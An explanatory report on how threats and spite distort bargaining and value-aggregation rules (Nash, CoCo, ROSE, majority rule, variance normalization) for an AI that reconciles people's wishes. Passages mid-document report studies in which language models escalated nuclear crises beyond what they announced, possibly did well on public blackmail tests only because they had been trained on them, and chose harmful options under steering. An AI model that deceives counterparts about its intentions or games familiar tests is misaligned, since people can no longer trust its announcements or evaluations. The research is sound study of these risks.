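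Spite can make destructive conflict more likely when the parties are uncertain about each other. Suppose Ann can make Ben one take-it-or-leave-it demand for a share of ten units. He will certainly accept if she asks for 6, but there is a 40% chance that he will refuse if she asks for 9, and then she harms him. If harming him leaves her 1 unit worse off, asking for 9 is worth 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 1 = 5 to her, so she asks for 6 and there is no conflict. If she enjoys harming him enough to gain 2 units overall, asking for 9 is worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2, so she asks for 9 and accepts a 40% chance of conflict because a refusal is now less bad for her. The Center adds that a spiteful agent also gains more from winning, since its opponent ends up with less.

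A little spite need not change anything. In this example, Ann still asks for 6 unless she values the harm at more than 1.5. Spite also doesn't affect the chance of conflict when both sides know each other's wishes and can make binding deals. Some deal is then always better for both than fighting, so Nash's solution contains threats but no conflict. Visible spite can even prevent fights, because others give in sooner to someone they believe would enjoy one. The Center suggests that training might produce spiteful AI systems because an agent that seems willing to accept losses from conflict gets more of what it demands.

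In the models of evolution that the Center draws on, selection favours neither altruism nor spite if nobody can observe them. An AI that reads everybody's preferences makes them all observable, so it creates the conditions in which spite is an advantage. The Center worries that making an AI less spiteful could get it worse deals, but expects this effect to be small because rivals may not know how spiteful it is or may already have committed themselves. Neither reason applies when one AI computes the bargain with full knowledge of both sides. When threats aren't binding, Ann would get 6 units less if she were cured of her enjoyment. A group expecting such a bargain would have a reason to keep its hatreds, or even to cultivate them.

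### How much threats could destroy

Nash's theory assumes that the parties always reach a deal. Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise*, from its 2025 series Better Futures, considers what happens if they sometimes don't. It presents trade between groups with different values as promising. For example, if one group wants a single galaxy to be a pleasant home for humans and another wants to fill the rest with happy minds, both can get almost everything they want. But if threats sometimes lead to harm, most of this value could be lost.

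How much value the future would lose to threats depends on the moral view used to judge it. If a small but meaningful share of resources goes to carrying out threats, Forethought considers a mostly great future likely only on views that cap how good the future can be, subtract bads from goods before applying the cap, and don't weigh bads much more heavily than goods. On a view that totals goods and bads separately and caps each at the same level, society would probably reach both caps, and the future would be worth nothing at best. If bads have no cap, or a much higher one, the future would probably be worse than nothing.

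Forethought doesn't estimate how many resources the threats would use, but the example of the hundred people gives a sense of the scale. For the 99, a hell on about half a percent of resources is enough to destroy half the value of the best future. If a hell were only as bad as the best future is good, it would take a quarter of all resources to do the same damage. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse explains that the series covers bad futures only briefly because it focuses on improving good ones, not because its authors consider bad futures very unlikely.

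People can also lose a lot to threats that nobody carries out. Forethought suggests that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to those who are more willing. In the ten-unit example, if Ben could threaten Ann in return but refuses on principle, he gets 0.5 units instead of 5. Forethought doubts that a system of laws against threats would be both acceptable to everyone and stable. Under such laws, Ann would get between 4.5 and 6 fewer units.

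### Making failed threats harmless

Another approach is to accept that threats will happen and make them less harmful. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give the example of Alice, who threatens to spend 100 dollars on negative advertisements about Bob's business unless he leaves the market. Bob could tell the AI agent that negotiates for him to care as much about preventing Alice from burning 100 dollars as about preventing the advertisements. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and at the same cost. If the talks fail and she burns it, Bob loses nothing. Preventing the burning is a *surrogate goal*, which works only if Alice believes the agent has it.

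Oesterheld and colleagues tested several ways of giving language models such a goal in 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. They wanted the model to give in to both equally often. Fine-tuning the model (training it further on examples) or splitting the task into three steps worked much better than just instructing it. In the three-step method, the first prompt asks whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money, the second asks the model to rewrite this as the ordinary threat, and the third asks it to respond to the rewritten version. Each prompt starts afresh, so the fact that the original threat was harmless doesn't influence the response. This method had the fewest side effects in other situations. The fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, which is now an old model.

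A surrogate goal removes the harm that follows failed talks but not the extortion, since Ann still gets 9.5 units. It also works better for strategic threats than for sincere ones. If Ann enjoyed hurting Ben, burning money would not satisfy her, so the substitute would have to be something harmless that she enjoyed just as much, and if she valued only the others' suffering, she would accept no substitute.

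### Threats and spite in language models

If AI systems bargain for people, their own readiness to threaten matters too. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, both players announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

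At least one side made nuclear threats in every game, but they seldom worked. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after the 268 nuclear-level actions, and only 18% of the time after the use of tactical nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The models' announcements were also a poor guide to their actions. At the higher levels of escalation, Claude Sonnet 4 went further than it had announced in 60 to 70% of cases.

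These results are a reason not to assume that threats lead straight to a deal. They are weaker evidence about the models' own preferences, because the prompts told the models to act as leaders with particular temperaments, in crises that often made backing down look disastrous, and some games had deadlines that rewarded a last-minute gamble. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of its games with one. The simulation also had no equivalent of a mediator who could see both sides' real preferences and propose a binding deal.

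Models may behave better in tests that they have effectively seen before. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated a blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario published in 2025, and found that none of four models carried out the harmful action. It attributes this to companies having had time to cover the public scenarios in training, and calls for harder, less public tests.

Experiments on punishment come closer to measuring spite. In *Outraged AI* (2025), language models and people played 60 rounds as an observer who watches one player divide resources with another, then decides whether to punish. The observer had lost nothing, so punishing brought no compensation. *Outraged AI* concludes that the models put emotion before cost when enforcing fairness, as one would expect of someone who wants the punishment itself. But the models reported their own emotions, and a model trained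 on human writing may describe outrage without wanting anyone to suffer.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used a game in which players contribute to a common pot and can then pay to punish one another. In general, the models punished more generous players more, although a model with 32 billion parameters mainly punished those who contributed little. People who punish generous players may be retaliating for earlier punishment, but the models showed almost no sign of this. The correlation between the punishment a player received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next ranged from −0.13 to +0.12. The punishment of generous players could reflect spite, or it could come from models playing each round without much regard for the last.

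Causing harm for no gain does not necessarily involve a wish to harm. *The Pain Axis* (2026) identified a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to pain and artificially strengthened it. Larger models that almost never harmed the user under normal conditions then often chose harmful options, even when these offered them nothing. The study interprets this mainly as a breakdown of the models' usual avoidance of harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research on spite still lacks evidence about how training might create a lasting wish to harm. Its review of 2025 describes experiments on whether training models in zero-sum games makes them more spiteful in general, but the center had not yet published the results.

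Language models may also misjudge the spite of the people they represent. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compared people's ratings of four motives with those of 200 simulated respondents per condition, generated by a Gemma model and four Claude models. An AI that relied on such simulations to work out a bargain would probably miss some sincere threats. It would concede less to punitive people, but if they could carry out their threats, it would also wrongly predict what they would do after rejecting the deal.

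## Bargaining rules designed to resist threats

In Nash's threat game, Ann gets 9.5 of the ten units because she could harm Ben, even though she would rather not. If she would enjoy harming him, she gets 11. People who dislike this result have had some success finding rules that don't reward the ability to hurt others. It is much harder to avoid rewarding the wish to hurt others, because a party that wants to do harm will do it unless it gets something for holding back.

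### The CoCo value

The search starts from a rule that rewards both. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, gave a simple formula for settling a game between two people who can pay each other. They call the result the CoCo value, short for cooperative-competitive value, and recommend it to arbitrators as efficient and fair. The formula splits any game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their payoffs, so their interests coincide. In the competitive part, each player receives half the difference between the two payoffs, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Ann's CoCo value is

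½ × (the largest total the two can reach together) + ½ × (the largest lead over Ben that she can guarantee).

In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog sellers choose between an airport with 40 customers a day and a beach with 100. The first earns 1 dollar per hot dog and the second earns 2. If they pick the same place, they share the customers equally. Together they earn the most, 240 dollars, if the first takes the airport and the second takes the beach. If each cared only about beating the other, both would go to the beach and earn 50 and 100 dollars, a lead of 50 for the second. The rule splits the 240 dollars equally, then moves half the lead from the first seller to the second, so the first should end up with 120 − 25 = 95 dollars and the second with 145. The second takes the beach, earns 200 dollars and pays the first 55.

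The CoCo value works well for hot-dog sellers, but it rewards Ann for being able to harm Ben. The largest total they can reach together is ten units. If Ann can make Ben lose 10 units by losing 1 herself, she can guarantee a lead of 9 over him. Her CoCo value is half the total plus half that lead, or 5 + 4.5 = 9.5. If she instead gains 2 units from harming him, she can guarantee a lead of 12 and gets 11. Nash's threat game gives the same results, and Kalai and Kalai point out that the main theories of bargaining with threats all agree when the parties can pay each other.

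A writer on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, objects to this in a series of posts, writing as Diffractor. Suppose Ann acquires an option that is worth nothing to her but that Ben would pay 1,000 dollars to avoid. As Diffractor notes in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the CoCo value lets her demand 500 dollars for not using it. If everybody expects an arbitrator to apply this rule, they all have a reason to invent nastier ways of hurting people, even if nobody ever uses them.

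### Which assumption to drop

Kalai and Kalai proved that the CoCo value is the only rule that meets six conditions. Diffractor blames the condition that having more possible actions never lowers a player's value. An example shows how this condition leads to the CoCo value. If Ann can only harm Ben, and Ben has a button that would instead give her 9.5 units and him 0.5, he should press it. Under the condition, giving Ann more options, including leaving Ben alone, can't lower her value, so she must still get at least 9.5 even though nothing now forces her to harm anybody.

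It may be reasonable for Ben to give up a lot to escape a harm that nobody could have prevented. According to Diffractor, it does not follow that he should give up as much when Ann could refrain from causing the harm. Extra options can also weaken a player. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent will swerve. She does worse with a wheel, because her opponent can then expect her to swerve some of the time.

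This is a good objection to paying Ann if she finds causing the harm tiresome, but a weaker one if she enjoys it. Her enjoyment then commits her to the harm in roughly the way a missing steering wheel commits a driver to going straight. She could refrain, but she has no reason to unless Ben offers her something.

Diffractor tentatively proposes changing what happens when talks fail. Ann and Ben would fall back on a plan that neither could gain by departing from, and they would divide equally whatever they gain by cooperating instead. The plan, which game theorists call a *correlated equilibrium*, may depend on a random signal that both can see, like a traffic light. If Ann loses something by harming Ben, she won't harm him when talks fail, and each gets 5 units. If she enjoys harming him, she will do it, and she gets 11, the same as when an AI predicts what she would really do.

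A tiny change in her taste can change the result sharply. If she dislikes harming Ben by a thousandth of a unit, she gets 5 units, and if she enjoys it by a thousandth, she gets slightly more than 10. If she is indifferent, both harming and not harming are possible fallback plans, and the rule permits anything from 5 to 10. A reader of Diffractor's post added that people would have a further incentive to change their preferences before bargaining, but didn't consider this a strong argument because the scheme doesn't reward honesty anyway.

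### The ROSE value

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value, which avoids this jump. The surplus is what the players gain by cooperating.

The simplest case is a game in which only one player can act and the other can only pay. Suppose that Ann likes to play the drums at night, which is worth 3 dollars to her and costs Ben 8. The best outcome overall is silence. Under the CoCo value, Ben pays her 5.50 dollars, half of the 11-dollar gap between her payoff and his when she drums. Under ROSE, he pays her 3 dollars, or a cent more, so that she does as well as she would by drumming, her favourite action. If she also buys a siren that she doesn't enjoy and that would cost Ben another 1,000 dollars, the CoCo payment rises to 505.50 dollars, while the ROSE payment stays at 3.

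Diffractor proved that in games of this kind, ROSE is the only rule that meets five conditions. Each player gets at least what they can secure alone, the players waste nothing, and options that only duplicate others make no difference. The player who acts never loses by having more options, and a weapon that is costless to fire doesn't affect the result. The proof is short enough to give for the drums:

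1. Suppose that Ann can only keep silent or press a button that takes 3 dollars from Ben and gives them to her. She can secure 3, Ben can't lose more than 3 unless he chooses to pay, and the two can't gain anything overall. So she gets 3.
2. Give her a weapon that destroys any amount of Ben's money at no cost to herself. By assumption, she still gets 3.
3. Add the drums. They make no difference, because she could already produce the same result by pressing the button and destroying another 5 dollars of Ben's.
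4. Take away the button and the weapon. She has fewer options, so she gets no more than 3, and she can still secure 3 by drumming.

When both players can act, chance decides who goes first. The first player commits to an action, expecting the second to respond in their own interest, and pays the second just enough to respond in the way that is best overall. The second can then propose a plan that is better still, guarantee the first what they have already secured, and keep the rest. A player's ROSE value is the average over the two possible orders. In a formula, it is

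½ × (the largest total) + ½ × (the most this player can secure by going first − the most the other can).

Suppose that Ann and Ben must both work to produce the ten units and that each would receive five. If Ann goes first and harms Ben, securing his cooperation takes ten units less, but there are also ten units less to gain from it. These effects cancel out, so she gains nothing from her power to hurt him. If her enjoyment of the harm is worth two units to her, she can secure seven by going first. If Ben goes first, he must also leave her seven, because she would get that much by working and harming him.

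| What harming Ben is worth to Ann | Her share under CoCo | With an equilibrium as the fallback | Under ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| She can't harm him | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −1 | 9.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 to 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
| 12 | 17 | 17 | 17 |

Under ROSE, Ann gets 5 units plus whatever the harm is worth to her, regardless of how much it hurts Ben. In the last row, she enjoys the harm more than Ben minds it, and she carries it out under all three rules.

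### A button that nobody enjoys pressing

Diffractor's main theorem on threats extends the siren example to any number of players. In any game, if every player gains buttons that destroy some of the other players' utility, and can press them alongside any other action, everyone's ROSE value stays the same. This holds however powerful the buttons are, even if one player's are far stronger than another's.

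The theorem assumes that pressing a destructive button lowers the target's payoff and leaves the presser's own payoff unchanged. It therefore covers strategic threats that the threatener loses nothing by carrying out, but not threats by someone who wants the harm. Diffractor also proved that small changes in the players' payoffs cause only proportionately small changes in their ROSE values. Someone who slightly enjoys pressing the button therefore gets slightly more in the bargain for not pressing it, but a punitive faction may enjoy pressing it a great deal, so its gain may be large.

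Suppose each of the hundred people in the earlier example controls 1% of all resources, and treat the 99 who agree as one party. The punitive person would use his 1% for a hell, which he values as much as controlling 2% for harmless uses. If everybody's gains are measured in resources, ROSE gives him exactly that 2%, whether the others value the hell at −100 or at −1,000,000. Nash's rule gives him 3.0% in the first case and everything in the second. Without his punitive wish, he would get 1% under either rule, so his leverage under ROSE is 1% of all resources. This is much better for his victims than the result under Nash's rule. But if he values only their suffering, harmless resources are no use to him. ROSE guarantees everyone at least what they can secure alone, so he will spend his 1% on a hell.

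Diffractor's earlier version for more than two players had trouble with that guarantee. It let every coalition bargain as one player, then gave each person their average contribution to the group over all the orders in which the group could form. The flaw showed up in a thought experiment where some people share a house with a bomb, which counts as a player. If the bomb explodes, everyone gets 0, including the bomb. If it doesn't, the bomb loses a dollar and the housemates are far better off. They would gladly pay the bomb a dollar, but the rule left it with only slightly more than −1, so it would prefer to explode.

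The final version puts the players in a random order and has them make deals one at a time. The bomb then gets at least 0, which it can secure by exploding. Diffractor also showed that no player gets more than their best outcome in the game without payments. For the bomb that is also 0, so it receives exactly its dollar. The bomb is a sincere threatener, and Diffractor treated failing to pay it as a fatal defect.

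### Harm with conditions attached

ROSE gives less protection against harm that depends on what the victim does. Suppose Ben has ten units and can give Ann as many as he likes, and Ann can only accept them. Her ROSE value is 0. A button that lowers Ben's utility by 100 whatever he does would not change this. But suppose she acquires a device that lowers it by 100 only if he keeps any of the units. If she goes first and arms it, his best response is to give her everything. If he goes first, she gains nothing by arming it, so he keeps everything. Averaged over the two orders, she gets 5 units, and a device ten times as destructive would get her no more.

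Diffractor concedes that threats of this kind still benefit the threatener, but only in proportion to what the threatener gets if the other side gives in. If both sides have such devices, the result is close to a coin toss over who gets their way, as with a random dictator. This is tolerable only if neither side's favourite outcome is a hell.

Fanatics often threaten harm conditionally, for instance by offering to spare anyone who converts. But a rule that ignored all conditional threats would go too far. One reader of the ROSE proposal gave the example of a homeowner who would fight a burglar to protect his gold. His readiness to fight is also a conditional threat, and it seems wrong to ignore it. Another reader remarked that conditional threats are hard to distinguish from conditional rewards, such as an offer to pay someone for doing a job.

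No other rule seems to have replaced ROSE. In a comment, Diffractor reported finding a rule that avoids the problem of conditional threats, then added that it didn't. Diffractor then described a different candidate that provably avoids the problem but still needed much work. Diffractor's later posts deal with other subjects, such as updateless decision theory.

### The honest baker

ROSE also gives very little to people who threaten nobody. In another reader's example, Bob has baked bread that is worth 5 dollars to Alice, and he can either give it to her or throw it away. Because he has no use for it himself, she owes him only a cent under ROSE, while the CoCo value would give him 2.50. Bob does better if he phones Alice before he bakes. If the ingredients cost 1 dollar, she will commit to paying 1.01 for bread that she is sure she wants, or 2.02 if she has an even chance of wanting it and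 pays only if she does. Either way, his expected profit is one cent.

ROSE gives a baker who bears his customers only goodwill one cent for the same reason that it protects against sirens. The baker loses nothing by throwing the bread away, and Alice loses something she values, so formally it is the same as pressing a button that destroys 5 dollars of hers. Most people would regard the first as declining to help and the second as an attack, but ROSE depends only on the payoffs. It does, however, fully compensate a sadist for the pleasure he gives up. An Ann who wants to harm Ben as much as she wants 2 units gets 2 units more than a kind Ann would.

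### When nobody can walk away

ROSE also applies to plain bargaining problems, where two parties must agree on an outcome or fall back on the disagreement point. At any efficient outcome, there is a rate at which one side's utility trades against the other's, and this rate puts both utilities in a common currency. Suppose that each side in turn takes the most it can get without pushing the other below the disagreement point, leaving the other the rest. An outcome is a *ROSE point* if it is halfway between the two results. The disagreement point matters only as a limit on what each side can demand, so making it worse for Ben helps Ann only if it was limiting her demand.

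Diffractor shows that at any ROSE point, both sides do at least as well as they would if a coin toss decided who gets their way, with the winner limited to outcomes the loser would accept rather than walk away. This is attractive for ordinary bargains. But it also guarantees a punitive side at least as good a result as the coin toss would give it, and Yudkowsky rejected choosing a dictator at random as a starting point for CEV because of what a punitive winner would do.

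Suppose the punitive person and the 99 bargain as two equal parties. If the 99 can walk away to an empty future, the only ROSE point gives him harmless control of half of all resources, as Nash's rule does. If their only alternative to a deal is the hell, there are two ROSE points. At one, he gets harmless control of everything. At the other, 49.5% of resources go to a hell and the rest to his harmless control, an outcome worth −49.5 to each of the others. He values harmless control half as much as a hell, and if he valued it any less, only the point with the hell would remain.

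When a bargain has several ROSE points, Diffractor proposes that the parties bargain again over which to choose, repeating until the remaining differences are tiny. A reader doubted that this would work, since one obstinate party could always threaten everything to avoid even a tiny loss. Diffractor has also not proved that ROSE always has a solution when the parties can't pay each other in a common currency, which is the normal case when people disagree about the future.

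### Refusing unfair demands

A party can also adopt a policy that protects it without an arbitrator. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A player who accepts any offer will get very little, but one who refuses anything less than an equal split will lose many deals with people who honestly disagree about what is fair. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, by Mikhail Samin, recommends a solution of Yudkowsky's that lies between these two policies.

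Suppose two players are dividing 12 coins and an equal split is fair. Under Yudkowsky's policy, if the proposer keeps 7, the other player should accept with a probability slightly below 6/7. The proposer can then expect slightly less than 7 × 6/7 = 6 coins, which is less than an equal split would give. If the proposer keeps 8, the probability should be below 6/8 by a slightly larger margin. A reader suggested a simpler policy of accepting with a probability equal to the share on offer. This also removes the incentive to make unfair offers, but it wastes more because more offers are rejected. A player offered 4 dollars out of 10 would accept only 40% of the time, compared with about 83% under Yudkowsky's policy.

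Ben could use this policy against Ann. Suppose she would lose 1 unit by harming him, and she demands 9.5 of the ten. If he accepts with a probability of just under 57%, she can expect no more than the 5 she would get by dealing fairly. If she makes the demand anyway, he can expect to lose about 4 units, whereas giving in would leave him with half a unit. The policy is therefore worthwhile only if Ann can predict it, which would be easy with an AI that reads everyone's intentions.

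The policy needs refinement when the parties can make several offers. Someone who refuses 1 dollar out of 10 half the time, but then accepts an equal split, can be exploited. A proposer who opens with that offer gets 9 dollars half the time and 5 the rest, for an average of 7. Samin proposes rejecting every early offer and applying the policy only to the last one.

A sincere threat raises a bigger problem. A commenter on the post pointed out that a supposed threat isn't a threat if carrying it out costs the party making it nothing compared with never having made it. For example, a bank that repossesses a house when the owner stops paying the mortgage is only acting in its own interest. Samin agreed, except for parties that have deliberately made themselves want to do the harm. He compared ordinary dangers to a boulder rolling downhill, which a sensible person avoids. But if somebody pushed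 the boulder because they expected people to get out of the way, he says, people should stand firm.

By this standard, Ben shouldn't refuse to pay Ann if she simply enjoys hurting him, just as he shouldn't refuse to avoid a boulder. But if she acquired that taste to improve her bargaining position, he should treat it as a threat, so he would have to know where it came from. With human hatreds, this will often be unclear. A sect may teach its children to hate outsiders partly because it believes in doing so and partly because outsiders make concessions to people they fear, and the children's hatred is real whatever the sect's reasons.

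Suppose the hundred people face the lottery if talks fail, the 99 regard 2.5% of resources as a fair share for the punitive person, and he demands 10%. If refusal left him with nothing, they could accept his demand a quarter of the time without making it worth more to him than the fair share. But refusal leaves him a 1% chance of a hell, which he values as much as 2% of resources, so they can accept only about 6% of the time. The other 94% of the time, everyone faces the lottery. Refusing this often can deter him from demanding the whole future, but it can't leave him with less than the equivalent of that 2%.

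Samin also expects that smarter people would ignore punishments meant only to deter them. If so, people who punish only as a deterrent would lose their power, but people who believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer would keep theirs, because they would punish even if it deterred no one.

Even against strategic threats, the policy may fail because threateners can make commitments too. A commenter on Samin's post noted that a target wants to commit to refusing no matter what the threatener does, and the threatener has the same reason to commit to threatening no matter what the target does. If both commit, the harm happens. The commenter suggested that targets might gain an advantage by cooperating with one another, but saw possible advantages for threateners too. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a similar danger in its research agenda on safer bargaining, where two AI systems could each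 commit to demanding 60% of a resource before either learns that the other has done the same. Fanatics who regard compromise as a sin pose this danger without committing in advance, because they are already unwilling to back down.

### A surrogate victim

If some negotiations are going to fail, the parties could agree to make failure less harmful. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. Surrogate goals, such as an agent's concern that nobody burns money, are one example. The Center's agenda also describes *simulated conflict*, in which the parties make the same demands as before but settle any disagreement by simulating a war and honouring its result. Neither method requires the parties to agree on what is fair, and neither is meant to change who gets what.

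The parties may still hesitate to join such a scheme, because someone who expects failure to do little harm might demand more, like an insured driver who takes more risks. One solution the Center considers is *participation independence*, under which each party makes the same demands it would have made if the other had refused to take part. The Center also warns that AI developers could rule out such schemes by accident, for example by forbidding an AI to change its goals without human approval and making no exception for surrogate goals when nobody is available to ask.

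The Center names single combat and counting coup as historical precedents. In counting coup, Native American warriors of the Great Plains won honour by touching an enemy and getting away. This could satisfy a warrior who wanted honour, but hardly one who wanted the enemy dead. A sincere punitive faction is like the second warrior. A safe Pareto improvement has to leave the faction better off by its own values, but replacing the real harm with a harmless substitute takes away what the faction wanted.

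The others may be able to compensate the punitive person for losing his chance of a hell. In the example of the hundred, the lottery gives him a 1% chance of a hell, worth 0.01 to him. If talks fail, the AI could instead give him a 2% chance of harmless control of everything, which is also worth 0.01 to him. The value of failure to each of the others would then rise from −0.01 to 0.98. He might also accept an illusion of a hell, with actors or unfeeling images in place of the heretics. If he values the illusion at 0.6, a chance of about 1.7% is enough.

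Under Nash's rule, he gets 3.0% of resources with the original lottery, but only 2% if the parties bargain again from the harmless lottery, since the others no longer have much to fear. He should therefore agree to the substitute only if the others promise him the original 3.0%, which amounts to participation independence. With that promise, the scheme protects the others from a hell if the talks break down, without changing his leverage. He also has an incentive to exaggerate how much he prefers a real hell to an illusion, unless the AI can tell what he really wants.

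Some people with punitive wishes might be satisfied by a deception like the judge's staged prison footage. This wouldn't work in a moral parliament of extrapolated delegates, because the delegates would know that nobody in the footage was suffering.

A faction that only wants to frustrate other people's preferences might be easier to redirect than one that values only real suffering, which would accept no substitute. If Ben truly came to hate seeing money burned, and Ann only wanted to thwart him, she could do it by burning money. But if only the AI negotiating for Ben had this surrogate goal, she would thwart only the AI, and would probably soon lose interest.

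## Majority rule and summed utilities instead of bargaining

Threats work in bargaining because the procedure has to assume some outcome if the talks fail, called the disagreement point. A designer could instead have the AI choose the outcome with the most votes, or the one with the highest total value when everyone's valuations are added up. Neither method has a disagreement point, so nobody can demand anything for holding back. In the example of the hundred people, the punitive one gets nothing under either method. The best future receives 99 votes and is worth 99 in total, while the hell he wants is worth 1 − 9,900 = −9,899. Under Nash's rule with a lottery as the default, his punitive wish gained him about 2% of all resources.

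### A united majority

Voting theorists often judge voting rules by the *Condorcet criterion*, which requires a rule to choose an option that would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote, whatever the margins. In an example from Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion*, French fries win because they beat one rival by 51 votes to 49 and another by 60 to 40. Sometimes no option beats all the others. LessWrong researcher Scott Garrabrant has proposed a version of the criterion in which people vote on lotteries over outcomes instead of on the outcomes themselves.

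In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg considers an AI that follows either version. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and, other things being equal, would mildly prefer that the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. A majority prefers this outcome to every alternative, so the AI brings it about. Allowing lotteries makes no difference, because the 51% would most prefer a lottery that is certain to produce this outcome.

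Suppose 51 of 100 people value the best future at 1 and the same future with the other 49 in a hell at 1.001. The 49 value the first future at 1 and the second at −100. Under majority rule the second future wins, which is better by 0.001 for each of the 51 and worse by 101 for each of the 49.

Hardly any real population contains 51% who agree about everything, but a majority needs to agree only about the hell. For any plan that leaves the 49% alone, the 51% all prefer the same plan with the hell added, so any option that beats every other one in a majority vote must include the hell. Cederborg adds that extrapolation could make united majorities more likely, for instance if many people turned out to value sharing the majority's values for its own sake.

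Majorities in ordinary politics rarely get to make this choice. They elect people to offices with limited powers, and courts and later elections restrain the winners. Majorities also change, so voters have some reason to spare a minority they might later join. Above all, persecuting 49% of a country is dangerous, and as Cederborg points out, a majority that barely cares about persecution won't vote for a policy that leads to civil war. An AI powerful enough to overcome any resistance would remove that danger. A vote on which AI to build next may also be the last vote, in which case nobody in the majority has to fear losing a later one. If the AI were weaker and needed the cooperation of millions of people, the minority could still resist in ways that harmed the majority, and even a small loss would outweigh a wish worth a thousandth of the best future.

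Settling votes by lottery would bring back some of the risk. The 49 could then vote for a future that ignored the majority's interests. If that future were worth 0 to the majority, the lottery would be worth about 0.51 to each of them and a deal that spared the 49 would be worth 1, so Cederborg expects the majority to back down at once. The majority could still demand large concessions for backing down, since the lottery is worth about −50.5 to each of the 49. A lottery would also restore the power of the small group of fanatics, which was the reason for dropping it.

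### Adding up pleasures

Adding up utilities takes account of how much people care, so it protects the 49, who would together lose 49 × 101 = 4,949 while the majority would gain only 0.051. But it doesn't protect one victim from a big enough crowd. Suppose the AI could torment one person for the enjoyment of 8 billion others, taking the victim from +1 to −100 and giving each spectator enjoyment worth a ten-millionth of the best future. The enjoyment adds up to 800, almost eight times the victim's loss. Even if the torment were worth −1,000,000 to the victim, the sum would still favor it as long as each spectator's enjoyment were worth more than about an eight-thousandth of the best future.

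Critics of utilitarianism have long used such cases, and some philosophers reply that pleasure in other people's pain doesn't benefit the sadist. Law (2008), in *Evil Pleasure is Good for You!*, examines several versions of this reply. Robert Adams thinks that only enjoyment of something excellent makes a life better. Fred Feldman describes a form of hedonism in which a pleasure counts according to how much its object deserves to be enjoyed. Geoffrey Scarre argues that sadists undermine their own self-respect, which they need to be happy. Hugh Upton's *Scarre on Evil Pleasures* (2009) accepts only that sadists partly undermine their self-respect.

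Law imagines two hardened sadists near a public torture session. One watches and enjoys it, and the other walks past without noticing. Both have missed the satisfactions open to kinder people, but the one who watched has at least enjoyed his day, so Law finds it hard to deny that he is better off. Law also thinks the crowds in these examples matter less than they seem to. Critics really object to counting even one sadist's pleasure in favour of the torture, and the crowds only draw attention to this.

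An AI that added up pleasure could usually avoid real torture by showing the spectators a convincing fake, like the judge's film of the prisoner, which would please them as much and hurt nobody. An AI that added up satisfied wishes couldn't do this if the spectators wanted the suffering to be real, and they might want that even if they would never see it. Much of this debate is about what is good for people, but CEV is based on what people would want, so a version that summed utilities would have this problem unless the designers left such wishes out, as the economist John Harsanyi proposed.

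### Equal variance and single-minded Bob

A plain sum also needs a common unit for different people's utilities, and it lets anyone with extremely strong preferences dominate everyone else. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) proposes a remedy, mainly for moral theories but also for people. It would rescale each person's utilities to have the same *variance*, the average squared distance from that person's mean. The aim is to give everyone an equal say. Suppose everyone starts out indifferent between all outcomes and gets the same amount of credit for moving outcomes up or down their scale. If the distance moved from indifference is measured in the ordinary geometric way, equal credit means equal variance.

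Most people would spread their credit over many outcomes. Cederborg imagines a man named Bob who spends all of his on one. Bob wants the AI to build one exact successor, and every other outcome is equally worthless to him. If all outcomes count equally, his influence works out as follows:

1. There are N possible outcomes. Bob's utility is 1 for his favourite and 0 for the rest.
2. His mean is 1/N and his variance is just under 1/N, so his standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 1/√N.
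3. Dividing by the standard deviation brings his variance to 1. His favourite is now worth about √N more than anything else.
4. An ordinary person finds many outcomes close to the best and many close to the worst. If these are two equal groups, a variance of 1 puts them at +1 and −1, a range of 2.
5. If Bob's favourite is among the worst outcomes for all 8 billion other people, they lose at most 2 each, or 16 billion altogether. Bob outvotes them once √N exceeds 16 billion, which means N above roughly 2.6 × 10^20.

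Sixty-eight yes-or-no details of the future are enough to produce more outcomes than that. In one of Cederborg's examples, the possible successors differ only in how many votes each person's delegate gets, from 0 to 10^20. With 8 billion people, the number of such designs has about 160 billion digits.

Ordinary people gain little if their utilities are spread more evenly than in step 4. If their utilities were spread uniformly between best and worst, the range would be about 3.5 instead of 2, and Bob would need about three times as many outcomes. Another method that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider makes Bob stronger. It equalises people's average distance from their own median outcome, which makes Bob's favourite worth N more than any other outcome, so 34 yes-or-no details are enough.

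Bob gets his way whatever he wants, so his power doesn't come from wanting harm. Cederborg worries about him because nobody can predict what such an unusual mind would ask for. An ordinary fanatic, who would be satisfied by any of a vast number of hells, has a much smaller range than Bob. A heretic who cares only about avoiding those hells has exactly the opposite utilities and cancels the fanatic out. If there were several Bobs with different favourites, their claims would be equally strong, and the other 8 billion people would decide which Bob won.

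The problem hardly arises between moral theories, because a person choosing what to do considers far fewer options. With Kira's three dishes, for example, after rescaling, a theory that cares about only one dish has a range of about 2.1, while a theory that spaces the three equally has a range of about 2.4.

### Does every outcome count equally?

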